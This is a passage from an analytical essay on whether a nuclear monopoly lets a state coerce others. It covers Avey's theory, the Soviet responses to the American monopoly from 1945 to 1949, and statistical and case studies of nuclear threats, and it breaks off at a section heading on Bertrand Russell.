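A nuclear monopoly also settles only two of the six factors that Downes and Glaser expect to influence a nuclear threat: the nuclear balance and the coercer's own vulnerability to nuclear attack. The other four are how much the coercer has at stake, how this compares with the target's stake, how strongly norms against nuclear use restrain the coercer, and whether it could get its way with conventional forces.

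### How a state without the bomb can defy one that has it

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate*, Avey argues that a government that has no nuclear weapons and does not want to give in should work out at what point its opponent would gain by using them, then keep its challenge below that point. The government sets its own red lines and gambles that they are stricter than the opponent's.

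A state gains most from a nuclear strike when it faces disaster and has no other way to prevent it. It gains nothing extra from using a nuclear weapon where conventional bombs would work as well. A strike can also harm the attacker's own interests. The attacker may ruin the territory it wants or kill the people it says it is freeing. Fallout and refugees may turn neighbouring states against it, and other governments may conclude that they need bombs of their own. The strike may also fail to stop the enemy, which would make the next nuclear threat less frightening. In 1990 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options against Iraqi forces and learned that seriously damaging one military unit would reportedly take seventeen small nuclear weapons.

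The weaker side can make a nuclear strike less useful and riskier for its opponent. It can fight over a remote place, take a little ground and then stop, or rely on guerrillas who offer few targets. Egypt planned in 1973 to advance only a few miles beyond the Suez Canal, and told Israel, through the Americans, that it would not go deep into the Sinai. The weaker side can also spread out its troops and look for a powerful friend who might intervene if nuclear weapons were used. Above all, it avoids threatening its opponent's survival or nuclear arsenal.

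Weak states have more freedom to defy a nuclear state than strong ones do, because fighting them is less likely to lead to nuclear use. A strong state's army might defeat the nuclear state's conventional forces, leaving the bomb as the only alternative to defeat. The strong state can't easily convince anyone that it will stop after a small gain, because it has the means to keep going. It might also overrun or destroy the nuclear weapons, which gives their owner a reason to use them early. A nuclear state that fears such an enemy is also likely to disperse its bombs and let more officers decide when to fire, which makes an accident more likely. China could contemplate destroying whole American divisions in Korea in 1950 partly because it had no means of threatening the United States itself.

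A state so weak that it has no plausible way to win or hold out will probably concede, but because of its opponent's army rather than its nuclear weapons. Avey's theory is also about what governments believe, and a government can misjudge how far it can go without provoking a nuclear strike.

A nuclear monopoly can limit what a strong rival dares to try without making it give anything back, and this is the part of Avey's theory that matters for the second premise. On Avey's reasoning, the Soviet Union, with its huge army, should have been very careful about attacking Americans. Keeping what it already held was less dangerous because that posed no new threat to the United States.

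### One arsenal, two demands

Suppose a nuclear monopolist makes two demands of the same government and backs both with the same bombs. The first is to withdraw its troops from a foreign city they have occupied. The second is to hand over power at home to the monopolist's government. For illustration, let L and M be 100 and q be 0.15 in both cases, and suppose the rulers value the city at 10 and their hold on their own country at 80.

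| Demand | Value to the target (V) | Chance the coercer could take it anyway (s) | Chance of punishment needed to make the target concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave this city | 10 | 0 | above 25% |
| Accept our government | 80 | 0 | above 95% |
| Accept our government, after military defeat | 80 | 0.9 | above 23% |

The demand to leave the city could succeed. It requires one act that the troops can complete in days and that outsiders can watch. The rulers keep their army and their country, so they can still resist a later demand. The coercionists' argument is strongest here because even a modest risk of atomic attack might outweigh the value of the city. The coercer would still have trouble making the threat believable. Bombing the garrison would wreck the city, and threatening the capital instead would give the rulers more reason to wonder whether the coercer wanted only the city.

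Rulers who accept a new government give up almost everything that the bombs could take from them. Schelling recognised that the people in charge may have "everything to lose and little to save" by yielding. He thought that Hitler could not be coerced but some of his generals could, so a threat could have worked on Germany only if the generals had overthrown him. Keeping q at 0.15 is also generous, because rulers who have given up their army and police cannot hold the coercer to its promises.

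A coercionist could object that L should be much larger, because losing several cities would be far worse for a country than losing its government. That may be true for the inhabitants, and with L and M at 1,000, the required chance of punishment falls from 95 per cent to 23 per cent. But the rulers make the decision, and they can lose their lives and power only once. A threat of destruction on that scale would also be harder to believe, because the coercer would be destroying the country it proposed to govern.

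Japan's surrender to a nuclear monopolist in 1945 is the best historical evidence that the second demand can succeed, but the case looks more like the bottom row of the table than the middle one. Japan could no longer defend itself, and the Americans were already bombing and blockading it and could eventually have invaded. Its rulers were refusing to give up something they were likely to lose anyway. They also knew Truman was willing to use atomic bombs, because he had just done so and had promised more.

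Troops need to leave a city only once, but a conquered people must keep obeying for years after it surrenders, so the coercer must be able to punish each new refusal. Schelling cites the terms that British airmen imposed on rebellious Arab tribes between the wars, which included paying a fine and handing over hostages. The hostages let the British enforce good behaviour without bombing the villages again, but the British needed somewhere to keep them and people to guard them. A state with atomic bombs but no army nearby could punish disobedience only by destroying more of what it was trying to rule.

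Many real demands fall between these two. If the Americans had insisted on free elections in Poland, they would have been asking Stalin to let a neighbouring country choose its government, and his answer would have depended on how much he valued controlling Poland.

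## How the Soviet Union behaved under the American monopoly

Stalin had to answer American demands about Eastern Europe within weeks of Hiroshima. That autumn he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were in different cities, so they discussed by cable what they would normally have discussed in person. Historians can see from these cables how the two men dealt with a rival that had the bomb when the Soviet Union did not.

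### The London meeting of 1945

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met in London on 11 September 1945 to prepare peace treaties with Germany's former allies. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, expected the bomb to make the Soviets more amenable. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to the Department of Energy's history of the period. Byrnes and the British refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had more broadly democratic governments.

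Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, quotes Stalin's orders to Molotov. On 12 September Stalin told him to concede nothing on Romania, and a day later added that the Soviets should not fear a meeting that ended without decisions. He reasoned that if the Allies signed a treaty with Italy on their own, the Soviet Union would have a precedent for doing the same in Eastern Europe. On 27 September he demanded "complete adamancy", even if the Americans offered concessions first. Molotov (1945), in *Molotov telegram to Stalin*, agreed that failure was better than significant concessions, though he still hoped for a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. At one tense moment Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The meeting ended in early October without even a final statement.

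Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the bomb. This is an inference, since the London cables he quotes deal with Romania, Italy, Japan and procedure and never mention the bomb. But Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, also finds that Molotov took a hard line in London to show that the bomb did not intimidate his country. Toughness won the Soviets nothing either, and they left without the trusteeship over Tripolitania, in western Libya, or the share in controlling occupied Japan that they had asked for.

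Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he now wanted to delay international talks on the bomb's future until the Allies had tried to "work out a decent peace".

### Iran in 1946

Iran is the best evidence for atomic compellence, because Soviet troops left territory they were occupying. In July 1945, according to documents in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Moscow ordered the creation of a separatist party in northern Iran. Soviet troops then stayed past 2 March 1946, the date by which the Allies had agreed to withdraw their wartime forces from the country. Iran complained to the new United Nations, and the last Soviet troops left in May. From 1952 Truman claimed that he had forced them out with an ultimatum to Stalin.

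*Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (Thorpe, 1978) argues that Truman invented the ultimatum and that scholars then repeated the story. The historian Jamil Gasanly infers from archives in Baku that, immediately after talks in Moscow with the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, failed, Stalin decided to withdraw. On 14 March the head of Soviet Azerbaijan warned the separatist leaders that international developments might force the Soviet Union out. The Security Council session that made the dispute an international issue came eleven days later. The warning suggests that outside pressure mattered, but it is not evidence of an atomic threat.

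Stalin wrote to Pishevari, the separatists' leader, on 8 May 1946 that Iran was not in a deep revolutionary crisis (*Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari*). He advised Pishevari to use the leverage the Soviets had given him to win concessions from Qavam.

Even if Truman did threaten Stalin, withdrawing from Iran was among the easiest demands to meet. The Soviet Union had already promised to leave, it valued northern Iran much less than Poland, and it had an oil agreement with the Iranian government. When Iran later broke that agreement, Soviet troops did not return, which is at least as good a sign of Soviet caution as the withdrawal.

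Stalin also dropped some demands when he met resistance. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet command forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. A year later Stalin pressed Turkey to revise the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused with American and British support, and he stopped pressing. In both cases the United States needed only to deter Stalin from gaining something he did not already have.

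### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the Americans tried to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb by offering to give up their own. On 14 June their delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control all atomic materials. No country could veto its inspections or penalties. Punishment for violations would be automatic (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The United States would eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

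Under this plan the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, then trust them to destroy it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that every country renounce atomic weapons. According to the University of Groningen's *The Atomic Age*, his proposal included no system of inspection or enforcement. The Americans would therefore have had to disarm with no way to check whether the Soviets were building a bomb. The Americans were also reluctant to give up their atomic deterrent because, as OSTI explains, they were demobilising their army and thought Soviet troops threatened Europe.

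The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to trace how the Soviet position changed. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov proposed adding inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. In public Molotov condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

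On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union did not need to veto the plan, because everyone knew it could do so in the Security Council, though the University of Groningen history describes it as having done so. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and if he was right, better terms would not have saved the plan.

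### Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union was least willing to yield in Eastern Europe. Within three years of the war's end, communists dominated the governments of Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Yugoslavia, Bulgaria and Albania, as well as the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States objected, but there is no sign that it threatened to use atomic bombs to change these governments.

The Americans did try to reassure the Soviet Union. In London, Byrnes offered a treaty to keep Germany demilitarised for 20 to 25 years, which should have appealed to a country that Germany had recently invaded. Molotov liked the idea, but Stalin told him that its real purposes included giving the United States an equal part in European affairs and undermining Soviet alliances with countries such as Romania. Pechatnov concludes that Stalin expected the Americans to leave Europe soon and did not intend to share the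 leading position there with anyone.

Late in 1945 Stalin welcomed a proposal from Truman that the American and Soviet armies leave Czechoslovakia at the same time. He gave up little by agreeing, since the Americans would be leaving too, and the withdrawal did not stop communists from taking over the country.

Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak.

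### The Berlin blockade

The most direct confrontation of these years began with Stalin's demand that the Western powers postpone creating a West German state or, failing that, leave Berlin. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, but the Americans, British and French occupied its western sectors. They had begun planning the new state in early 1948, and on 18 June they told the Soviets that their zones would soon have a new currency. Molotov thought that losing in Germany would mean having lost the war. Soviet forces suspended road traffic between the western zones and Berlin on 19 June, and rail and river traffic five days later.

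On 15 July the United States announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain. These aircraft were not among the few modified to carry atomic bombs, and the Americans sent no bombs with them. Avey thinks the Soviets probably knew this, and adds that they already expected the Americans to use atomic weapons if war came. The Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) had approved new anti-aircraft forces on 30 June, chiefly to protect Moscow. The Soviets continued the blockade after the American announcement.

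But the Soviets did much less than they could have. They could have crippled the airlift without firing a shot by jamming its radars. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the air routes into the city. The Soviets announced gunnery practice and formation flights in the air corridors but mostly did not carry them out. They also let food, coal and other goods reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. American intelligence officers judged in October 1948 that trade with the east still met the vast majority of those sectors' needs. Victor Gobarev, who studied the Russian archives, found that Soviet forces in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack.

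Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for another meeting of foreign ministers, where the Soviets confirmed Western rights of access to Berlin. The founding of the West German state went ahead.

Avey attributes part of this restraint to fear of an atomic war, as his theory predicts for a state with a strong army. But he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin. He relies on their general views of the bomb and on behaviour that fits his theory.

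That behaviour has other possible explanations. At first both sides doubted that an airlift could supply the city, so Stalin had reason to wait. There were economic reasons to keep some trade open, and the Soviets could not fully seal off the western sectors. Shooting down transport aircraft would also have meant war with the United States, which had a much larger economy, and Stalin would have had reason to avoid that war even if the Americans had had no atomic bombs.

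### What Stalin thought of the bomb

Some writers think the bomb had little effect on Soviet decisions other than the decision to build one. Others think the monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks. Both can point to his stubbornness and his public remarks. In September 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war.

In private, however, Stalin told his scientists that "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff was alarmed at the thought of the United States using even ten or fifteen bombs against major Soviet cities. In 1950 Stalin worried that a few atomic bombs could destroy Moscow.

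Soviet decisions made at the time support recollections like Gromyko's and are stronger evidence. Soviet military plans from late 1946 and early 1947 included defence against atomic attack. The Soviet Union improved its radars, interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft guns and began work on anti-aircraft missiles. It would have done some of this without an atomic threat, but Avey thinks the threat made the work more urgent. He argues that Stalin belittled the bomb in public to discourage the Americans from trying to blackmail him.

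Stalin's public and private views were more compatible than they look. He could believe that a small American arsenal would not win a war, and that the Americans would therefore not attack without warning, yet still fear what they would do if war began. These beliefs gave him a strong reason to avoid war with the United States but much less reason to make concessions in peacetime.

### The Soviet bomb programme

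Stalin's most consequential response to the monopoly was to order a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb. He devoted large amounts of money and labour to it despite the state of the Soviet economy. The monopoly was not his only reason for wanting a bomb. Soviet spies had gathered information on Anglo-American work during the war, and in 1942 Stalin had reportedly talked of future weapons that would dominate the world. But while the Soviet Union was fighting Germany, it had put few resources into a project that seemed unlikely to succeed; Hiroshima then made it urgent.

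The Soviets also tried to make the American bomb harder to use. From 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, led a publicity campaign meant to embarrass the United States out of using it and to reassure Soviet client states. In 1947 Molotov claimed that the secret of the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". Time magazine pointed out that American scientists had been saying the same for two years, and that the hard part was the technology needed to build one.

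After the Soviet test of August 1949, Stalin said that if the test had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb on the Soviet Union. If he meant it, he had feared an attack but still did not make the concessions the Americans wanted.

### What the monopoly may have prevented

The Red Army could have overrun most of Western Europe in months but did not try. The bomb may have deterred Stalin, or he may never have wanted to invade, and the two cases would look much the same from outside. Few senior American officials at the time expected him to start a war deliberately, and until 1947 he told French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments.

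Four years of peace prove little about whether the bomb deterred Stalin, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on what a historian already believes about his intentions. Suppose the historian begins by thinking it equally likely that the bomb would have stopped any invasion and that it made no difference. If there was only a 5 per cent chance that Stalin would have invaded without the bomb, the peace should raise the historian's confidence in the bomb from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent, because peace was very likely either way. If there was a 50 per cent chance of invasion, the same four years should raise that confidence to 67 per cent.

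Stalin's restraint towards the Berlin airlift is better evidence of deterrence because he wanted the blockade to succeed and had the means to disrupt the flights, yet he let them defeat it. Fear of war probably restrained him, but the evidence does not show how much of that fear was due to the bomb.

The failures of compellence are easier to see. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan and continued building its own bomb. A fair objection is that the Americans hardly tried to use the bomb to compel, since Byrnes only hinted at it and the bombers sent to Britain could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin's conduct shows that possessing the bomb did not by itself make other states obey, but he never faced an explicit threat to destroy Moscow unless he withdrew from Poland.

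## What later cases and statistics show about nuclear monopolies

The United States hardly tried to compel anyone with its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, so those years cannot show how often such attempts work. Nine more states have since built nuclear weapons, and most of them have had disputes with states that had none. Political scientists have studied these disputes to see whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it wants. Some find that a monopoly helps, while others find that it makes no difference, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

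### Threats that worked and threats that failed

The largest comparison is *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. It examines 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if it did not get one. States made some of these threats jointly, so the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about fifty of those pairs. *Standoffs* counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

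Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. Where the challenger had a nuclear monopoly over its target, the success rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in all other cases. In a statistical model that allowed for conventional strength, the importance of the issue, past conflict and signals of resolve, a nuclear challenger had a 29 per cent chance of success and a nonnuclear challenger 41 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. They therefore claim only that the bomb does not help challengers, not that it hurts their chances. Their results stayed much the same when they counted partial compliance as success, when they allowed up to about 100 deaths, and when they excluded cases before 1945.

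The 16 per cent comes from the chapter's lists of cases, which contain 44 threats by a nuclear state against a state without nuclear weapons, seven of them successful. Three of the seven are a single event in 1994, when the United States, Britain and France made the Bosnian Serbs withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Perkovich (2017) pointed out this triple counting in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. It makes little difference to the success rate, because the lists also repeat joint threats that failed. If each joint threat counts once, five of 35 succeeded, or 14 per cent.

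None of the 44 threats came from the United States between 1945 and 1949, which is a more serious problem for judging Dustin's argument. The earliest American threat on the lists dates from 1961. The study excludes demands by states already at war, so it leaves out Japan. In most of the 44 disputes, a nuclear attack was barely imaginable. For example, South Africa told its neighbours to stop helping the African National Congress, and the United States told North Korea to release a captured ship. Such cases are good evidence that owning nuclear weapons is not enough to make other states obey, but weak evidence about what happens when the owner threatens to use them.

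Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied 348 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995, including those in which no one had made a threat. According to Perkovich, states with nuclear weapons won concessions at a rate of 35 per cent and states without them at 36 per cent.

Kyle Beardsley raised several objections to the book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020). Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. The states that build nuclear weapons may also be those that were already struggling in disputes, and they might have done even worse without the bomb. A state in a stronger position will also probably ask for more. A government that used to demand a border post might demand the whole province once it has the bomb, and could then fail as often as before but gain more when it succeeds.

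Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer the last objection. About 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of those made by non-nuclear challengers, so nuclear states do not seem to have picked weightier issues. But this comparison does not measure how much territory the challengers wanted.

### Crises and wars

Beardsley and Victor Asal wrote one of the main studies that find nuclear monopolists have an advantage. According to Downes and Glaser, the study covers 79 pairs of states in 36 crises from the International Crisis Behavior database, each crisis involving at least one nuclear state. Kroenig, who finds that the state with the larger arsenal has an advantage, used the same database but kept only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, leaving 52 pairs in 20 crises.

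The main weakness of both studies is that a state can win a crisis without coercing anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in roughly 85 per cent of the crises in the database. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Americans had not threatened the Soviets and the Soviets had conceded nothing.

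Avey counts 16 wars between a nuclear state and a nonnuclear one from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. He adds that the nonnuclear state frequently started the conflict. These findings are hard to reconcile with Brodie's view that a monopoly deters war.

The count is less useful for judging how much a monopoly deters, because it leaves out how many opportunities for war there were. A world of 190 states, nine of them nuclear, has 1,629 pairs (9 × 181) in which one side has a monopoly and 16,290 pairs (181 × 180 ÷ 2) in which neither side has the bomb. With 16 wars in the first group and 19 in the second, a pair with a monopoly would be about eight times as likely to have fought as a nonnuclear pair. That would not mean that monopolies cause wars, because most pairs of nonnuclear states are far apart and have nothing to fight about, whereas the nuclear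 states include the great powers, which have interests almost everywhere.

### Why the studies disagree

Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States because the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure of coercion because Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Both descriptions are accurate, but Sechser and Fuhrmann's is the one that measures whether the threat worked. A study that mixes victories by force with victories by threat will make strong states look better at threatening than they are.

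The studies also contain very few nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found one in only six of the fifty pairs in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in which the challenger had nuclear weapons. They found one in about five of Beardsley and Asal's pairs (6 per cent) and about nine of Kroenig's (17 per cent). Coercionists reply that nobody needs to mention the bomb, because an opponent always takes it into account. Robert Trager, introducing the roundtable, compares this with drivers obeying a traffic officer who carries a gun, though the gun is probably not why they obey her.

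Selection is a harder problem, because governments that expect to lose a dispute may give way before anyone makes a threat, and those concessions never appear in the data. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which neither side has nuclear weapons, and the weaker side gives way before any threat in 20 of them. The other 80 lead to threats, of which 33 per cent work, adding about 26 concessions for a total of 46.

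Now suppose there are another 100 disputes in which the stronger side has a nuclear monopoly, and 50 opponents give way early. The other 50 are the most stubborn, so only 16 per cent of the threats against them work. That adds eight concessions, for a total of 58. The monopoly produces 12 more concessions than in the first 100 disputes, but in a study that looked only at threats, it would appear to halve the success rate.

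The two success rates in this example are Sechser and Fuhrmann's, but the numbers of early concessions are invented, and nobody has shown that early concessions are so common in reality. Downes and Glaser doubt that they are, because a government would not expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue and so would have no reason to give way in advance. A concession large enough to justify such a threat would be easy to see, and they know of no examples. A government that did foresee a nuclear threat could also wait, since the threat might never come and the government could still concede if it did. Sechser and Fuhrmann also tried a model that jointly estimates the chance of a threat and the chance of its success, and again found no advantage for nuclear states.

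Selection can also make nuclear superiority look like a disadvantage. Downes and Glaser describe a 2023 study by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, who argue that a state with a small arsenal will stay in a dispute with a much stronger one only if it cares a great deal about the outcome. Its threats are then more believable than those of the stronger state, which usually has less at stake.

### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

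To study nuclear threats directly, Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a nuclear state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, in words or by military signals, to use a nuclear weapon if the demand was not met. They excluded purely deterrent threats. In the 2024 version of their paper, they found ten threats in nine cases and judged that three had worked.

| Date | Coercer | Target | Demand | Type of threat | Worked? |
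|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Expected | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Surprise, then expected | Yes |
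| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Expected | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Expected | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Expected | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | Expected | No |

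With three successes in ten threats, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent if the threats were a random sample. Reclassifying a single disputed case also changes the observed rate by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann list Suez as a success because Britain and France withdrew, while Downes and Glaser attribute the withdrawal to American economic pressure. The two pairs of authors also disagree about the Soviet threats to China. Every target lacked nuclear weapons in only two of the ten threats, those to Japan and Egypt. One of those worked, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate for monopolies.

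Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help a threat succeed when the threat surprises the target, but not when the target saw it coming and stayed in the dispute anyway. Two of the four surprise threats worked, counting Cuba, compared with one of the six expected ones. The difference fits their theory but could easily be chance, and they sorted the cases knowing how each had ended.

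With so few real threats to study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran experiments that presented British members of Parliament and members of the public with an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. According to the abstract reproduced in National Affairs' *credible threats*, automated nuclear threats can be more credible and make people more willing to back down. This supports Schelling's point that a threat is more frightening when nobody has to choose to carry it out. But people answering a survey are in no danger, and the experiments do not test a monopoly because Britain has its own nuclear weapons.

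### Japan in August 1945

Japan is the clearest surprise case, because its leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. On 26 July 1945 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", which the Japanese could reasonably have taken to mean more firebombing. On 6 August the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. Truman then warned that more such attacks would follow unless Japan accepted the Allied terms. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria and the Americans bombed Nagasaki, killing another 35,000 people. Japan accepted the terms on 15 August.

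By then the United States and Japan had been fighting for more than three and a half years. Each had a good idea of the other's conventional strength and determination, so the bomb was the main new fact about American power. The Americans had a strong reason to keep using it, because an invasion of Japan would have killed many people, and there was no established norm against nuclear weapons to restrain them.

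Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack brought Japan's surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack and Richard Frank to the bombs. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow, which was still neutral, would help them negotiate better terms, and the invasion ended that hope. But even Hasegawa found that by the day after Hiroshima, most of the cabinet knew that many more cities might suffer the same fate. The Soviet attack came only three days after Hiroshima, which makes the effects of the two very hard to separate.

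The cabinet remained divided after the atomic bombings and the Soviet entry into the war, until Emperor Hirohito intervened in favour of surrender. His broadcast to the nation on 15 August mentioned the enemy's new bomb, but his message to the armed forces two days later gave the Soviet entry as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to determine whether the bombings or the Soviet entry mattered more to him, but they are confident that the bombings played a significant part.

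Even if the atomic bombs were the main reason Japan surrendered, Japan was already losing the war, and no later government could be surprised in the same way that such weapons existed. An American ultimatum over Poland in 1946 would have fallen somewhere between the two types of threat, since Stalin knew about the bomb but not whether Truman would use it in that dispute.

### Cuba and the Sino-Soviet border

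In the other two successes, both sides had nuclear weapons. In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, believing he could make them operational before the Americans noticed. When the Americans noticed, President Kennedy demanded that he remove the missiles, blockaded the island and put American nuclear forces on higher alert. By 25 October Khrushchev had concluded that he could not keep the missiles without a war, and that the war would become nuclear.

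Downes and Glaser count the American move to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert, as the nuclear threat in the Cuban missile crisis. But they acknowledge that news of it reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He was responding to what he thought was an imminent invasion. Kennedy was also afraid. Despite having a far larger arsenal, he promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Beardsley points out in the Trager and colleagues roundtable that if the status quo is the situation before the Soviet deployment, one could describe the Soviet Union as the successful coercer.

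The Soviet threats to China are closer to a case of monopoly, because the Soviets believed they could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty soldiers. Moscow wanted to resume border talks, but Beijing refused. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and Beijing still refused. In August Soviet diplomats asked other governments, including the United States, how they would react to a strike on the real sites.

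This time Chinese leaders were frightened. They ordered people and industry evacuated from large cities and mobilised the border provinces. On 7 October they agreed to talks without preconditions. The Soviets may have been bluffing. In an article that September, a Soviet writer with known KGB connections warned of a nuclear strike, then added that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war. Perkovich (2026) takes this as a hint that the Soviet alert was more an attempt to compel China than preparation for an attack.

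The Soviets' nuclear threat against China got them very little. China came to the talks but refused to compromise, and the Soviets made most of the concessions that followed. Sechser and Fuhrmann call the threat a feeble success at best. Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviets had demanded only talks, and that they stopped making nuclear threats once they got them.

The case also shows how hard it is to separate expected threats from surprises. Downes and Glaser class the threat as expected, yet they think Mao probably gave Soviet nuclear weapons no thought when he ordered the ambush, which is close to their own definition of surprise.

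### Korea, Egypt and Iraq

In the autumn of 1950 China attacked American troops in Korea. China had no atomic bombs, although its Soviet ally had by then tested one. The American arsenal failed to deter China, but the case does not test an explicit nuclear ultimatum. Truman said in November that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea, but he made no demand, and his government hastily retracted the statement. President Eisenhower and Dulles later claimed that nuclear threats had made China agree to an armistice in 1953. Downes and Glaser reject the claim because none of the accounts of how the Americans delivered these threats stands up to scrutiny.

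In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a massive assault on Israeli forces, even though Israel had nuclear weapons and Egypt was unusually vulnerable to nuclear attack. Most Egyptians lived in the narrow Nile valley, below the Aswan High Dam. According to a 1964 official American report quoted by Avey, one well-placed nuclear device could send a wall of water 400 feet high down the valley. Egypt's limited aims in the Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, fit Avey's theory.

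Later in that war Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, asked for American and Soviet troops to intervene together. President Nixon refused and warned him of the consequences if the two nuclear powers confronted each other on Egyptian soil. The table lists this warning as the 1973 threat, though it barely qualifies as one. A Soviet official, Victor Israelyan, reported at second hand that Sadat dismissed the American nuclear alert as "cheap blackmail".

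Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990 is a harder case for the view that a nuclear monopoly compels other states. The United States and Britain both had nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. Iraq could meet their demand to leave Kuwait without losing its government or any of its own territory, and they had the conventional forces to drive it out anyway. If Saddam Hussein had expected to lose Kuwait in any case, even a small fear of nuclear attack should have made him leave. He stayed, so he must have thought he could survive a conventional war on acceptable terms, or that leaving would not end the pressure on him. Neither the United States nor Britain made a nuclear threat over Kuwait by Downes and Glaser's definition, so his defiance does not show that he would have ignored one.

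During the war that followed, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, which also had nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the Trager and colleagues roundtable, sees such attacks as a sign that nuclear weapons have limited power even to deter states without them.

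## Why the United States did not attack or issue an ultimatum

Dustin's third premise is that the United States could have ruled other states but chose not to. Several prominent people in the 1940s did want to use the monopoly. Some wanted to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum, and others wanted preventive war, which is war started to keep a rival from becoming more dangerous.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

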